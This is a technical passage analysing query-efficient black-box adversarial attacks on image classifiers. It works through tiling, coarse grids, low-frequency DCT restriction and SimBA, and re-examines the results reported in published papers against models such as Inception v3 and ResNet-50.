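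*Leveraging Coordinate Momentum in SignSGD and Muon* (2025) uses an estimator called JAGUAR, which stores the gradient coordinate by coordinate. It samples single coordinates and keeps information from earlier steps about the others. On an image with 268,203 pixel values and a limit of 10,000 queries, such an estimator would measure at most 4% of the coordinates, leaving almost all of the stored gradient empty.

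The same problem of scale affects the MNIST results. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an attack that samples 20 random directions per step has sampled one for every dimension after about 40 steps. On Inception v3, NES with 50 pairs per step would need more than 5,000 steps, or over half a million queries, to do the same. Memory can multiply k/d by a moderate factor, but the product remains tiny when d is this large. Improving the estimate much further requires reducing d, as Ilyas and colleagues did in their full attack by giving neighbouring pixels a shared value.

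## Estimating the gradient in tiles

In tiling, the attacker divides the image into blocks of b × b pixels, estimates one gradient value per block and colour channel, and uses it for all b² pixels in the block. This leaves far fewer values to estimate. Tiling assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values, just as they usually have similar colours in a photograph. If this assumption holds, the attacker loses little by ignoring the differences inside a block.

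### How much of the gradient fits into tiles

Replacing each value of the true gradient g with the average over its block gives the projection of g onto the space of tiled vectors, which are constant on every block. This projection is the tiled vector closest to g. Its squared length divided by that of g is the energy share ρ, and its cosine with g is √ρ. The table shows two invented blocks of four pixels, with the same magnitudes but different signs.

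| Gradient values in the block | Average | Energy share | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 16/18 = 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 3, −1, 2, −2 | 0.5 | 1/18 = 0.06 | 0.24 |

In the second block, the positive and negative values nearly cancel, so the average keeps almost nothing of the gradient. Tiling therefore works only if neighbouring gradient values mostly have the same sign.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues measured how well tiling preserves the gradient's direction on 5,000 random ImageNet images. For a range of tile lengths b, they averaged each true gradient over b × b tiles, copied the averages back to the pixels, and took the cosine between the result and the original. They describe the cosine as relatively high even for large tiles, and conclude that an attacker can divide the number of unknowns by b² and still estimate a vector that points in nearly the same direction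 as the gradient. The cosine needed for tiling to help depends on how many unknowns the tiles remove.

### What a smaller space saves

Let the attacker query only directions inside a subspace S with m dimensions, and let g_S be the projection of g onto S. The rest of g is perpendicular to S, so for any direction u inside S the measured slope ⟨g, u⟩ equals ⟨g_S, u⟩. In the full space, k random perpendicular directions capture an expected share k/d of the squared length of g. By the same argument, k such directions inside S capture a share k/m of the squared length of g_S, which is ρ‖g‖². The expected squared alignment with the true gradient is therefore

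cos² = ρ·k/m  (for k ≤ m)

Dividing by k/d gives the gain over the full space:

gain = ρ·d/m

After m directions the attacker knows g_S exactly, and further queries inside S cannot raise the squared alignment above ρ. An attacker searching the full space can exceed ρ, but needs about ρ·d directions to reach it.

Reducing the number of unknowns does not help by itself. A random subspace of m dimensions contains an expected share m/d of the gradient's squared length, which cancels the d/m gained by estimating fewer unknowns, so the net gain is (m/d)·(d/m) = 1. Random grouping, a query-saving method that Bhambri and colleagues describe in their survey, has the same weakness. The attacker picks pixels at random and estimates one gradient value for the whole group. If the gradient values are scattered around zero, they cancel as in the second block above, and groups of 36 pixels keep only about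 1/36 of the energy. The attacker can move every pixel after fewer queries, but each query is no more informative than before. Square tiles do better only because they group pixels with similar gradient values.

The derivation does not depend on the bandit method, so tiles can be added to other estimators. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) combines the same spatial prior with a random gradient-free estimator, although that attack also uses a surrogate model.

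### Six-pixel tiles on Inception v3

Ilyas and colleagues used tiles of 6 × 6 pixels. About 50 of these fit along each side of a 299 × 299 image, which reduces the number of unknowns 36-fold, from 268,203 to 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500. Tiling neither helps nor hurts when ρ equals 1/36, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.17. The next table gives the gain for several possible cosines, along with the alignment of an estimate from 100 random directions. Without tiles, that alignment is 0.019.

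| Cosine of tiled and true gradient | Energy share | Gain in squared alignment | Alignment from 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 3.2 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.9 | 0.058 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 17.5 | 0.081 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 35.8 | 0.115 |

The attacker breaks even at a cosine of only 0.17, an angle of 80 degrees, so the tiles can miss 97% of the gradient's squared length before the attacker is worse off. The full gain of 36 would require all gradient values within a tile to be equal, which is not true of any real gradient.

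Adding tiles to the bandit attack takes only a small change. The latent vector v and the random direction u have 7,500 entries, and the attacker copies each entry to every pixel in its block before querying the classifier and before updating the image. The memory of earlier rounds works as before.

### What tiles added to the bandit

The comparison on Inception v3 used the same 10,000 images as the test of memory alone. The last row is again calculated from the failure rates and the means over successful attacks.

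| | Memory only, ℓ∞ | Memory and tiles, ℓ∞ | Memory only, ℓ2 | Memory and tiles, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 11.6% | 4.6% | 30.4% | 15.5% |
| Mean queries on images NES solved | 1,214 | 703 | 2,421 | 999 |
| Mean queries over all successes | 1,781 | 1,117 | 2,690 | 1,858 |
| Mean with each failure counted as 10,000 | 2,734 | 1,526 | 4,912 | 3,120 |

On the images that NES solved, tiles reduced the mean number of queries by 42% under the ℓ∞ bound and by 59% under the ℓ2 bound. They also cut failures by 60% under ℓ∞ and by 49% under ℓ2. Memory alone had reduced the same means by 30% and 18%, so tiles contributed more than memory under both bounds.

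This comparison nearly isolates the effect of tiling. Ilyas and colleagues list one set of bandit parameters for each bound, and both versions share all of them except the tile size, which applies only to the tiled version. In their published code, *blackbox bandits* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, 2018), tiling can be switched on or off separately. The shared settings may still suit one version better than the other.

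Tiling reduced the number of unknowns by a factor of 36, but the number of queries by a factor of only 1.7 under ℓ∞ and 2.4 under ℓ2. If the number of queries fell in proportion to the gain in squared alignment, the cosine between the tiled and true gradients would be just 0.22 under ℓ∞ and 0.26 under ℓ2. These values are hard to reconcile with Ilyas and colleagues' description of the cosine as relatively high, so an energy share below 1 probably doesn't fully explain why the number of queries fell so little.

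Step length also contributes. Both versions of the bandit moved the image by the same fixed length, so the first-order gain per step grew with the alignment rather than its square. Tiles of 6 pixels could then save at most a factor of √36 = 6, and would save a factor of 3 at a cosine of 0.5. The loss also curves, so even a perfect direction would not raise it at a constant rate.

Tiling limits the perturbation as well as the gradient estimate. Each of the bandit's steps is constant on each block, so their sum is too, except where pixels are clipped at black or white. To first order, the best tiled ℓ2 perturbation raises the loss by √ρ times as much as the best unrestricted one of the same length. If this cosine, √ρ, is 0.5, the attacker needs a perturbation twice as long for the same effect. This hardly matters for images that need only a small perturbation, but the attack may slow down or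 fail on those that need most of the permitted length.

These attacks made too few queries to reach the limit that tiling places on the accuracy of the gradient estimate. A successful ℓ∞ attack with tiles took 1,117 queries on average, enough to measure about 560 directions, or 7% of the number of unknowns.

Ilyas and colleagues overstate some of their results. They write that, on the images NES solved, the full attack was 2.5 times as query-efficient as NES under ℓ∞ and 5 times under ℓ2. Their table gives 1,735/703 = 2.5 for ℓ∞ but 2,938/999 = 2.9 for ℓ2. They also describe the attack as six and three times less likely to fail, but the failure rates in the table give factors of 4.8 and 2.2.

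The bandit with memory and tiles lost its advantage over NES on VGG16, an older convolutional network, under the ℓ2 bound. It failed on 17.2% of the images, compared with 11.6% for NES. The bandit's successful attacks took a mean of 594 queries, compared with 1,244 for NES, but on the images that NES solved, the bandit's mean was 1,219.

That figure of 1,219 most likely includes queries spent on failed attacks, because it cannot be an average over successes alone. NES solved 88.4% of the images and the bandit failed on 17.2%, so both solved at least 71.2%. At an average of 1,219 queries, those images alone would have taken the bandit more queries than all its successes together. If the Inception v3 figures of 703 and 999 also include failures, they somewhat understate how fast the bandit was on the images that both attacks solved. With each failure counted as 10,000 queries, the means over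 all VGG16 images are almost equal, at 2,212 for the bandit and 2,260 for NES.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked VGG16 with the settings they had tuned on Inception v3, so the result doesn't show whether the tiles, the step size or another setting caused the additional failures. Under ℓ∞, where they also reused the Inception v3 settings, the bandit failed on fewer images than NES did on VGG16 (8.4% compared with 10.5%).

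On ResNet-50 under ℓ∞, the combined priors reduced the mean number of queries on the images NES solved from 1,397 to 594, a factor of 2.4. Dashtbani and colleagues measured a factor of 3.3 in their 2026 test, calculated over all successful attacks. Both factors include the effect of memory as well as tiling.

### Coarse grids in ZOO and AutoZOOM

Attacks through a coarse grid predate the bandit. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) optimised a small noise image of 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarged it to 299 × 299 pixels before adding it to the photograph. It used bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values gradually and so leaves no visible block edges. The derivation for tiles also applies here, with m = 3,072 and a different subspace. ZOO measures 128 coordinates per step at two queries each, so a full pass over the coordinates takes 24 steps in the small space and almost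 2,100 in the full one.

Untargeted attacks in the small space had a success rate of 88.9% on 150 ImageNet images within 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries. Their perturbations were on average 3.2 times as long as those of an attack with access to the weights. The coarse grid may explain part of this excess. Stopping early may explain another part, since Chen and colleagues expected more steps to reduce it.

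Optimisation is faster in a small space, but that space may contain no adversarial example. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a hierarchical attack that starts on a coarse grid. When the loss stops improving noticeably, the attacker enlarges the noise found so far to a finer grid and continues there. The finer grid can represent the coarse noise at least approximately, so the attacker keeps the progress already made.

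They demonstrated the hierarchy on a photograph of a bagel for which even an untargeted attack had failed on the 32 × 32 grid. The goal was to make Inception v3 classify it as a grand piano. The attack moved to a 64 × 64 grid after 2,000 steps and to 128 × 128 after 10,000, and first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the hierarchy, the attack had not succeeded after 20,000 steps, and its final loss was 62.4, compared with 11.7 for the full method. The paper's only ablation of the hierarchy is on this one image.

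On the finer grids, ZOO also used the coarse noise to decide where to measure next. It divided the image into 8 × 8 regions and sampled more coordinates from the regions where the noise had changed the pixels most. Without this importance sampling, the first success on the bagel came at step 17,403, about 560,000 queries later. Unlike tiling, importance sampling does not reduce the number of unknowns.

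A year later, *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) kept the bilinear enlargement but replaced ZOO's coordinate measurements with measurements along random directions in the small space. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with 50 ImageNet images, again with about 3,000 unknowns, ZOO succeeded on 76% of the images and took a mean of 2.2 million queries to reach the first success. AutoZOOM succeeded on all of them, with a mean of 14,229 queries.

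Most of this 99.4% reduction comes from using fewer queries per step. ZOO used 256 queries per step, while AutoZOOM, with its random directions, used two until its first success. Dividing the mean query counts by these numbers gives about 8,700 steps for ZOO and 7,100 for AutoZOOM, so the attack did not need more steps with random directions. The coarse grid contributed nothing to the reduction, because the ZOO baseline used the same bilinear scaling and the same number of unknowns.

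Tu and colleagues tested the effect of the number of unknowns separately by running AutoZOOM with and without a reduced space. The reduced space saved roughly 35–40% of the queries on both MNIST, where it had 4 times fewer dimensions than the full space, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where it had 16 times fewer. On these small images, even a 16-fold reduction in unknowns therefore cut the queries only by a factor of about 1.6. The saving was far larger on ImageNet, which has larger images. They report that a space with 87 times fewer dimensions saved at least 95% of the queries there, and the attack in the full space did not succeed within 200,000 queries.

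This ablation replaced bilinear enlargement with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, here using separate, unlabelled ones. The autoencoder requires no surrogate classifier, but it requires data and training. On ImageNet, the autoencoder version needed 13,525 queries, only 5% fewer than the bilinear version. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder version needed 259 queries and the bilinear version 624 at the same setting, so one cannot simply attribute the savings measured there to interpolation.

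### Tiles without gradient estimates

An attacker can use tiles without estimating a gradient. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) combines tiles with evolution strategies, which propose random changes and keep the good ones. The perturbation is ε·tanh(τ), with one number τ per tile and channel, so it stays within the ℓ∞ bound for any τ and the search needs no projection.

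Their simplest method, the (1+1) evolution strategy, keeps the best τ so far. In each round it adds random noise of scale σ and queries the result once. If the loss is at least as good, it keeps the new τ and doubles σ. Otherwise it keeps the old τ and divides σ by 2^(1/4), so one success in every five rounds leaves σ unchanged. The noise comes from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large values. These help because the best perturbations usually lie at the bound, where τ goes to infinity. With 50 tiles, replacing Cauchy noise with Gaussian noise lowered the success rate from 97.3% to 92.8%.

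A more elaborate method, CMA-ES, learns which combinations of tile values tend to improve the loss and stores them in a covariance matrix. For 7,500 unknowns, the matrix has 56 million entries, which is slow but feasible to work with. For all 268,203 pixel values, it would have 72 billion, so tiles save computation as well as queries. Diagonal CMA, a variant that needs less computation, learns only one scale per unknown.

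Meunier and colleagues tested these methods and the bandit on Inception v3 with 30 and with 50 tiles, using ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Their other settings suggest that these numbers count tiles along one side of the image, which would make the tiles about 10 and 6 pixels wide.

| Attack | Mean queries, 30 tiles | Mean queries, 50 tiles | Success, 30 tiles | Success, 50 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
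| Bandit with memory and tiles | 1,007 | 995 | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy noise | 466 | 510 | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| Diagonal CMA | 533 | 623 | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| CMA-ES | 589 | 630 | 98.9% | 99.2% |

Tile size mattered little between 6 and 10 pixels. Going from 30 to 50 tiles per side multiplies the number of unknowns by 2.8, but no mean query count changed by more than 17%. Part of that increase must come from the additional hard images that the evolution strategies solved with finer tiles. The search method mattered more, since with 50 tiles per side the (1+1) strategy used about half as many queries as the bandit and solved slightly more images.

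The ranking of the evolution strategies changed for targeted attacks on 1,000 images with a limit of 100,000 queries. With 50 tiles for all three methods, CMA-ES succeeded on every image with a mean of 6,662 queries, the bandit succeeded on 92.5% with a mean of 25,341, and the (1+1) strategy succeeded on 83.2%.

Meunier and colleagues also found that a single random tiled pattern often fools a classifier. They changed each tile by +ε or −ε at random and queried the classifier once per image. The most effective number of tiles was the same for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN and for all the noise levels they tried. Inception v3 was the hardest to fool, which they tentatively attribute to its mixture of filter sizes. When they tried a series of independent random patterns on Inception v3, 38% of the images were eventually misclassified, half of them within six queries. On VGG-16-BN, one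 version of their attack had a median of two queries, too few for any real optimisation.

The energy-share formula explains part of this. To first order, a random tiled pattern typically changes the loss √(ρ·d/m) times as much as random per-pixel noise of the same length. With 30 tiles per side and a cosine of 0.5, the factor is 5. Half of the patterns lower the loss, but if an image is near the boundary between two classes, one pattern that raises the loss enough will change its classification. Tiles therefore save some queries by making larger random changes to the loss rather than by improving the gradient estimate. Meunier and colleagues leave a fuller explanation to later work.

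### Tiles that are too small or too large

Very small tiles save few queries, and one-pixel tiles save none. Very large tiles average over gradient values with opposite signs, and the coarse perturbations they allow may not include an adversarial example. The best size between these extremes depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

Doubling the tile length divides the number of unknowns m by four, so the gain ρ·d/m rises unless the energy share ρ falls to a quarter or less. The share falls to a quarter on average if the averages of neighbouring tiles are uncorrelated, and it falls less if they are positively correlated. Judged by the gain alone, larger tiles are therefore better as long as this correlation is positive. The reason to stop earlier is that ρ is also the ceiling, and it falls with every increase in tile size.

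Suppose that on Inception v3, 12-pixel tiles have an energy share of 0.12 and 6-pixel tiles have one of 0.25. With a fixed gradient, the larger tiles reach their maximum of 0.12 after 1,875 directions, at which point the smaller tiles have reached 0.06. The smaller tiles reach 0.12 after 3,600 directions and then continue to 0.25. The larger tiles are therefore better for an attacker who expects to succeed quickly, and the smaller tiles are better for one with a difficult image and many queries. Starting with large tiles and switching to smaller ones later, as in ZOO, combines the two advantages.

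Meunier and colleagues varied only the number of tiles in attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. They attacked 1,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels with a limit of 20,000 queries. With 32 tiles per side, each tile is one pixel, which is equivalent to no tiling.

| Tiles per side | Unknowns | Bandit, success | Bandit, mean queries | CMA-ES, success | CMA-ES, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
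| 10 | 300 | 29.1% | 1,429 | 30.4% | 363 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 33.8% | 1,802 | 40.2% | 1,676 |
| 32 | 3,072 | 34.8% | 1,993 | 40.2% | 2,311 |

With 10 tiles per side, CMA-ES was fast but failed on about a quarter of the images that it could solve with finer tiles. Each additional success at 20 tiles per side needed about 5,700 queries, if the other images took no longer than before. Removing the tiles altogether brought no further successes and raised the mean number of queries by 38%, because the attack was searching more dimensions than it needed. The bandit attack's success rate rose slightly with each refinement, so tiles made that attack faster but caused some failures.

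An attacker can also use queries to choose the scale. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes PSBA, which progressively searches for the best scale. PSBA uses only the predicted class, so its query counts are not comparable with those of score-based attacks.

Another way to avoid choosing a tile size is to treat neighbouring gradient values as correlated without forcing them to be equal. *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes the correlations with a Gaussian Markov random field, a model in which each value depends directly only on its neighbours. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient under such a model, and the k measured slopes satisfy Ag = y, the expected gradient given the measurements is

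ĝ = ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹y

If Σ is the identity, this is the minimum-norm least-squares estimate, which assumes nothing about the gradient. If Σ is the projection onto tiled vectors and the queries are tiled too, it is the tiled estimate. A matrix between these extremes makes smooth gradients more probable without ruling out fine detail, so the estimate's accuracy has no fixed limit. The 2020 paper reports that its attack typically needs fewer samples than earlier gradient-based ones. The attacker has to estimate how strongly neighbouring gradient values are correlated instead of choosing a block size.

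## Restricting the search to low frequencies

Tiles make a perturbation smooth by giving neighbouring pixels the same value. An attacker can also make it smooth by building it from low-frequency waves. Any image is a weighted sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes in brightness, and high-frequency waves describe fine texture and sharp edges. The low-frequency prior is the assumption that low-frequency waves carry enough of the gradient for an attacker to ignore the rest. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, took the idea from JPEG compression, which works because low-frequency waves hold most of a photograph's content. They suspected that convolutional networks learn to respond mainly to the same waves.

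### The cosine transform and how to sample from it

Take one colour channel of N × N pixels, with rows and columns numbered from 0. The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, uses the waves

φ(i, j) = cos( (π/N)·(i + ½)·j )

where i is a pixel's position along one axis and j is the frequency. For j = 0 the wave is constant, and each increase of j by 1 adds half a cycle across the image. In two dimensions, the transform multiplies a vertical wave by a horizontal one and assigns a coefficient to each pair of frequencies:

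V(j₁, j₂) = c(j₁)·c(j₂) · Σ X(i₁, i₂)·φ(i₁, j₁)·φ(i₂, j₂)

The sum runs over all pixels, with c(0) = √(1/N) and c(j) = √(2/N) for every other j. The inverse adds the waves up again:

X(i₁, i₂) = Σ c(j₁)·c(j₂)·V(j₁, j₂)·φ(i₁, j₁)·φ(i₂, j₂)

where the sum runs over all pairs of frequencies. The factors c make the waves perpendicular to one another and give each a length of 1. V is therefore the same vector as X in other coordinates, and the two have the same Euclidean length.

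To sample low-frequency noise, the attacker chooses a frequency ratio r between 0 and 1, draws random values for the coefficients whose two frequencies are both below rN, sets the other coefficients to zero and applies the inverse transform. Each colour channel gets its own draw. The noise has r² times as many dimensions as the image. For a 224 × 224 image with three colour channels, r = 1/8 leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions.

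In a channel of 4 × 4 pixels with r = 1/2, only four coefficients can differ from zero. Suppose the attacker draws V(0,0) = 0.5, V(0,1) = −1.2, V(1,0) = 0.8 and V(1,1) = 0.3. The inverse gives this noise:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Row 1 | −0.11 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Row 2 | −0.43 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Row 3 | −0.66 | −0.35 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

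The values rise steadily from the lower left to the upper right. The four coefficients and the sixteen pixel values both have a Euclidean length of 1.56.

On a 224-pixel image, tiles of 8 × 8 pixels leave as many unknowns as r = 1/8, but the two spaces differ. Tiles have sharp edges, which require high frequencies. If every tile has an independent random value, about 38% of the pattern's squared length lies outside the lowest 28 frequencies per axis. Averaging random low-frequency noise over the tiles likewise loses about 38% of its squared length. Tiles also let an attacker change one region without changing the others, whereas a cosine wave covers the whole image.

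### What the restriction gains and costs

Guo and colleagues first tested random low-frequency noise without any search. They added noise of a fixed Euclidean length to 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how often ResNet-50 misclassified them. The noise caused the fewest errors at r = 1, where it is ordinary pixel noise, and the most near r = 1/8.

The energy-share formula may explain why r has a best value. Halving r, like doubling the tile length, helps unless it cuts the energy share ρ to less than a quarter. The peak suggests that this happens around r = 1/8. But the test included noise of length up to 20, four times the usual ℓ2 bound of 5, and a linear approximation may not hold that far.

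Their second test measured how much the restriction hinders an attacker who has the model's weights. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and kept only the low-frequency coefficients of the gradient. The lengths in the table are calculated from the mean squared errors.

| r | Dimensions | Mean squared error | Equivalent ℓ2 length | Success |
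|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 | 56.0% |

With 2,352 dimensions the attack still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared error was 2.5 times as large and the perturbations were 1.6 times as long. With 147 dimensions it failed on almost half of the images. The error does not rise further between r = 1/16 and r = 1/32, probably because the attack now fails on the images that need the longest perturbations, and the error excludes failures.

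At r = 1/16, even an attacker with exact gradients typically needs a perturbation of length about 5, which equals the usual ℓ2 bound. A black-box attacker follows a much less accurate gradient and would often reach the bound before succeeding. At r = 1/8, the length needed with exact gradients is somewhat below the bound.

### NES with low-frequency noise

Low-frequency NES draws its random directions from the low-frequency space, so its gradient estimate contains only low frequencies. If the attacker moves each pixel by the sign of the estimate, as is usual under an ℓ∞ bound, the step has sharp edges wherever the estimate changes sign, and these edges reintroduce some high frequencies.

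Guo and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images, each assigned a random target class. They used r = 1/2, ε = 0.03 and a limit of 100,000 queries.

| | NES on pixels | NES at r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median queries | 22,389 | 12,444 |
| Mean queries | 31,879 | 17,558 |
| Success | 94.7% | 98.6% |
| Mean ℓ2 length | 6.85 | 6.92 |

The median number of queries fell by a factor of 1.8 while the success rate rose, so the reduction did not come from failing on more of the hard images. Keeping a quarter of the dimensions can raise the squared alignment with the gradient by at most a factor of 4, and the alignment by at most 2. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the alignment, a factor of 1.8 means that the lower half of the frequencies along each axis contains about 81% of the gradient's squared length. If it is inversely proportional to the squared alignment,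 the share is 45%.

They found that low-frequency NES was not very sensitive to r and used the same value for every image. This is a little surprising, since r = 1/8 could multiply the squared alignment by up to 64. Either the energy share falls almost as fast as the number of dimensions, or the smaller reach of the attack cancels much of the gain.

The autoencoder version of AutoZOOM needed fewer queries than low-frequency NES for targeted attacks, with a mean of 13,525. However, its perturbations had an average length of 26.74, almost four times that of low-frequency NES, and it attacked Inception v3 instead of ResNet-50. The difference in queries is therefore weak evidence of which method estimates gradients better.

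Low-frequency noise also speeds up the boundary attack. This attack uses only the predicted class, so its query counts are not comparable with those of score-based attacks. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier misclassifies, adds random noise, moves a little towards the original image, and keeps the result only if it is still misclassified. With low-frequency noise, the median number of queries needed to reach a mean squared error of 0.001 fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

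Part of this saving comes from using fewer queries per iteration, not from restricting the search to low frequencies. The pixel version used two queries, whereas the low-frequency version fixed one of its step sizes and needed only one query. That change alone could account for a factor of 2 in the 3.6-fold saving.

For the boundary attack, Guo and colleagues chose the frequency ratio r separately for each image. They started several runs at r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 and stopped the worse half after every 500 iterations until one ratio remained. With a fixed ratio, larger values of r made fast progress for about 2,500 iterations and then stalled, while smaller values were slower at first but ended with smaller perturbations. One would expect the reverse in gradient estimation, where a small search space should speed up early progress but limit later progress. Near the end of a boundary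 attack, however, few random changes leave the image misclassified, so a space dense in adversarial directions may help most at that stage.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

An attacker can also test low-frequency waves one by one, without combining them into a gradient estimate. SimBA, the Simple Black-box Attack, does this with any set of perpendicular directions of length 1. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, repeat three steps until the classifier errs:

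1. Draw a direction q at random from those not yet used.
2. Query the image with εq added. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, query the image with εq subtracted. Keep this change if the probability falls, and discard q if it does not.

The basic version of SimBA changes one colour value of one pixel at a time, while SimBA-DCT adds or subtracts one cosine wave. In both, ε is the length of one step, not the perturbation bound. A targeted attack differs only in keeping changes that raise the probability of the target class. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, about as expected if the first sign tried is right half of the time.

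The length of the perturbation follows from the choice of directions. After T directions the perturbation is

δ = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_T q_T

where each α is ε, −ε or 0. Its squared length is the sum of all products αₜαₛ⟨qₜ, qₛ⟩. For perpendicular directions of length 1, ⟨qₜ, qₛ⟩ is 0 when t ≠ s and 1 when t = s, so

‖δ‖² = Σ αₜ² ≤ T·ε²  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ √T·ε

The bound holds with equality if the attacker keeps a change along every direction. Guo and colleagues use ε = 0.2, so a perturbation of length 5 allows 625 accepted steps. Halving ε allows four times as many steps, but each raises the loss only about half as much.

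SimBA is closer to gradient estimation than its steps suggest. Suppose the loss is linear, the attacker always finds the right sign, and the slopes along the directions follow a Gaussian distribution. After T directions in a space of m dimensions, the squared alignment of δ with the gradient is about 0.64·ρ·T/m, compared with ρ·T/m for a gradient estimate from the same directions. SimBA's alignment is about a third lower because it takes equally long steps along steep and flat directions. However, it uses no queries for measurement alone, and every accepted query improves the image. Both formulas are proportional to the energy share ρ, so low frequencies should help SimBA for the same reason they help NES.

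### What the cosine waves added to SimBA

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 images on ResNet-50. They allowed at most 10,000 directions in untargeted attacks and 30,000 in targeted ones, with up to two queries per direction.

| | SimBA, pixels | SimBA-DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: median queries | 944 | 582 |
| Untargeted: mean queries | 1,665 | 1,283 |
| Untargeted: mean ℓ2 length | 3.98 | 3.06 |
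| Untargeted: success | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Targeted: median queries | 7,038 | 4,854 |
| Targeted: mean queries | 7,899 | 8,824 |
| Targeted: mean ℓ2 length | 9.53 | 7.04 |
| Targeted: success | 100% | 96.5% |

Searching over cosine waves instead of pixels reduced SimBA's median number of queries by 38% in untargeted attacks and 31% in targeted ones, and the perturbations were shorter. But in targeted attacks the mean number of queries rose by 12%, and the search over cosine waves still failed on some images after 60,000 queries, while the search over pixels succeeded on all of them. Guo and colleagues put the share of failures at about 2.5% in the text, but the success rate in their table implies 3.5%.

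The order in which the attack uses its directions explains much of this tradeoff between speed and success rate. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it runs out. If these fractions apply along each axis, it starts with 2,352 waves. It uses each wave once, for a change of at most 0.2, so it cannot add more of a low-frequency wave when an image needs it, or correct a sign that was right early on but wrong later. Once the starting waves are used up, only higher-frequency ones are left, and these usually have smaller slopes. In the pixel version, the unused directions are about as good late in the attack as at the beginning, so it starts more slowly but stays effective for longer.

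After 30,000 directions, SimBA-DCT has reached almost half of the frequencies along each axis. Its failures therefore show only that one pass through the waves did not find an adversarial example for these images, not that the low frequencies contain none. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing the frequency range separately for each image, but leave this to later work.

A cosine wave is also a more reliable direction. Adding or subtracting the wave lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of random waves, compared with 73% of pixel directions. If the loss were linear, one of the two signs would always work. A linear approximation is less likely to hold for a pixel step, which changes one colour value by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, than for a wave of the same Euclidean length, which changes no value by more than 0.002.

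In the same comparison, the bandit attack with memory and tiles took a mean of 5,251 queries and succeeded on 80.5% of the images. SimBA needed about a quarter to a third as many queries, without estimating a gradient. But this comparison imposed no ℓ2 limit on SimBA, so its perturbations could grow with every accepted step. The limit matters on hard images. In the comparison with the Square Attack on Inception v3, which enforced a bound of 5, SimBA-DCT failed on more than a third of all images.

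The advantage of cosine waves disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, SimBA needed a median of 297 queries with pixels and 312 with cosine waves, and both versions succeeded on every image. Tu and colleagues likewise reduced the number of queries much less on small images than on ImageNet.

### Fewer dimensions or more sensitive frequencies?

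To produce these savings, the low frequencies must contain more than their proportional share of the gradient's squared length, since searching a random subspace of the same size would save nothing.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, restricted gradient-based attacks on 299-pixel ImageNet images to low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT frequencies. They compared the four bands at equal numbers of dimensions, from 256 × 256 coefficients per channel down to 32 × 32. The low band always gave the highest success rate. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and then enlarging it, produced the same pattern as the low band, so the benefit does not depend on using cosine waves.

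However, the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one on an undefended network, and did better mainly against adversarially trained networks. This is consistent with the query savings. Sharma and colleagues used the gradients of the attacked model or of other models instead of estimating them with queries, so restricting the search could only remove possible perturbations. A black-box attacker also loses those perturbations but gets a better gradient estimate from each query.

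Sharma and colleagues measured attack success rather than the gradient itself. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect networks to be sensitive to particular waves. A convolution applies the same small filter everywhere, so a wave comes out with the same frequency but stronger or weaker. If a network consisted only of such layers, without activation functions, changes in image size or edge effects, the input direction with the largest effect would be a wave of a single frequency. Real networks are not linear, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested this idea by adding one wave at a time to images and counting how many of the network's predictions changed.

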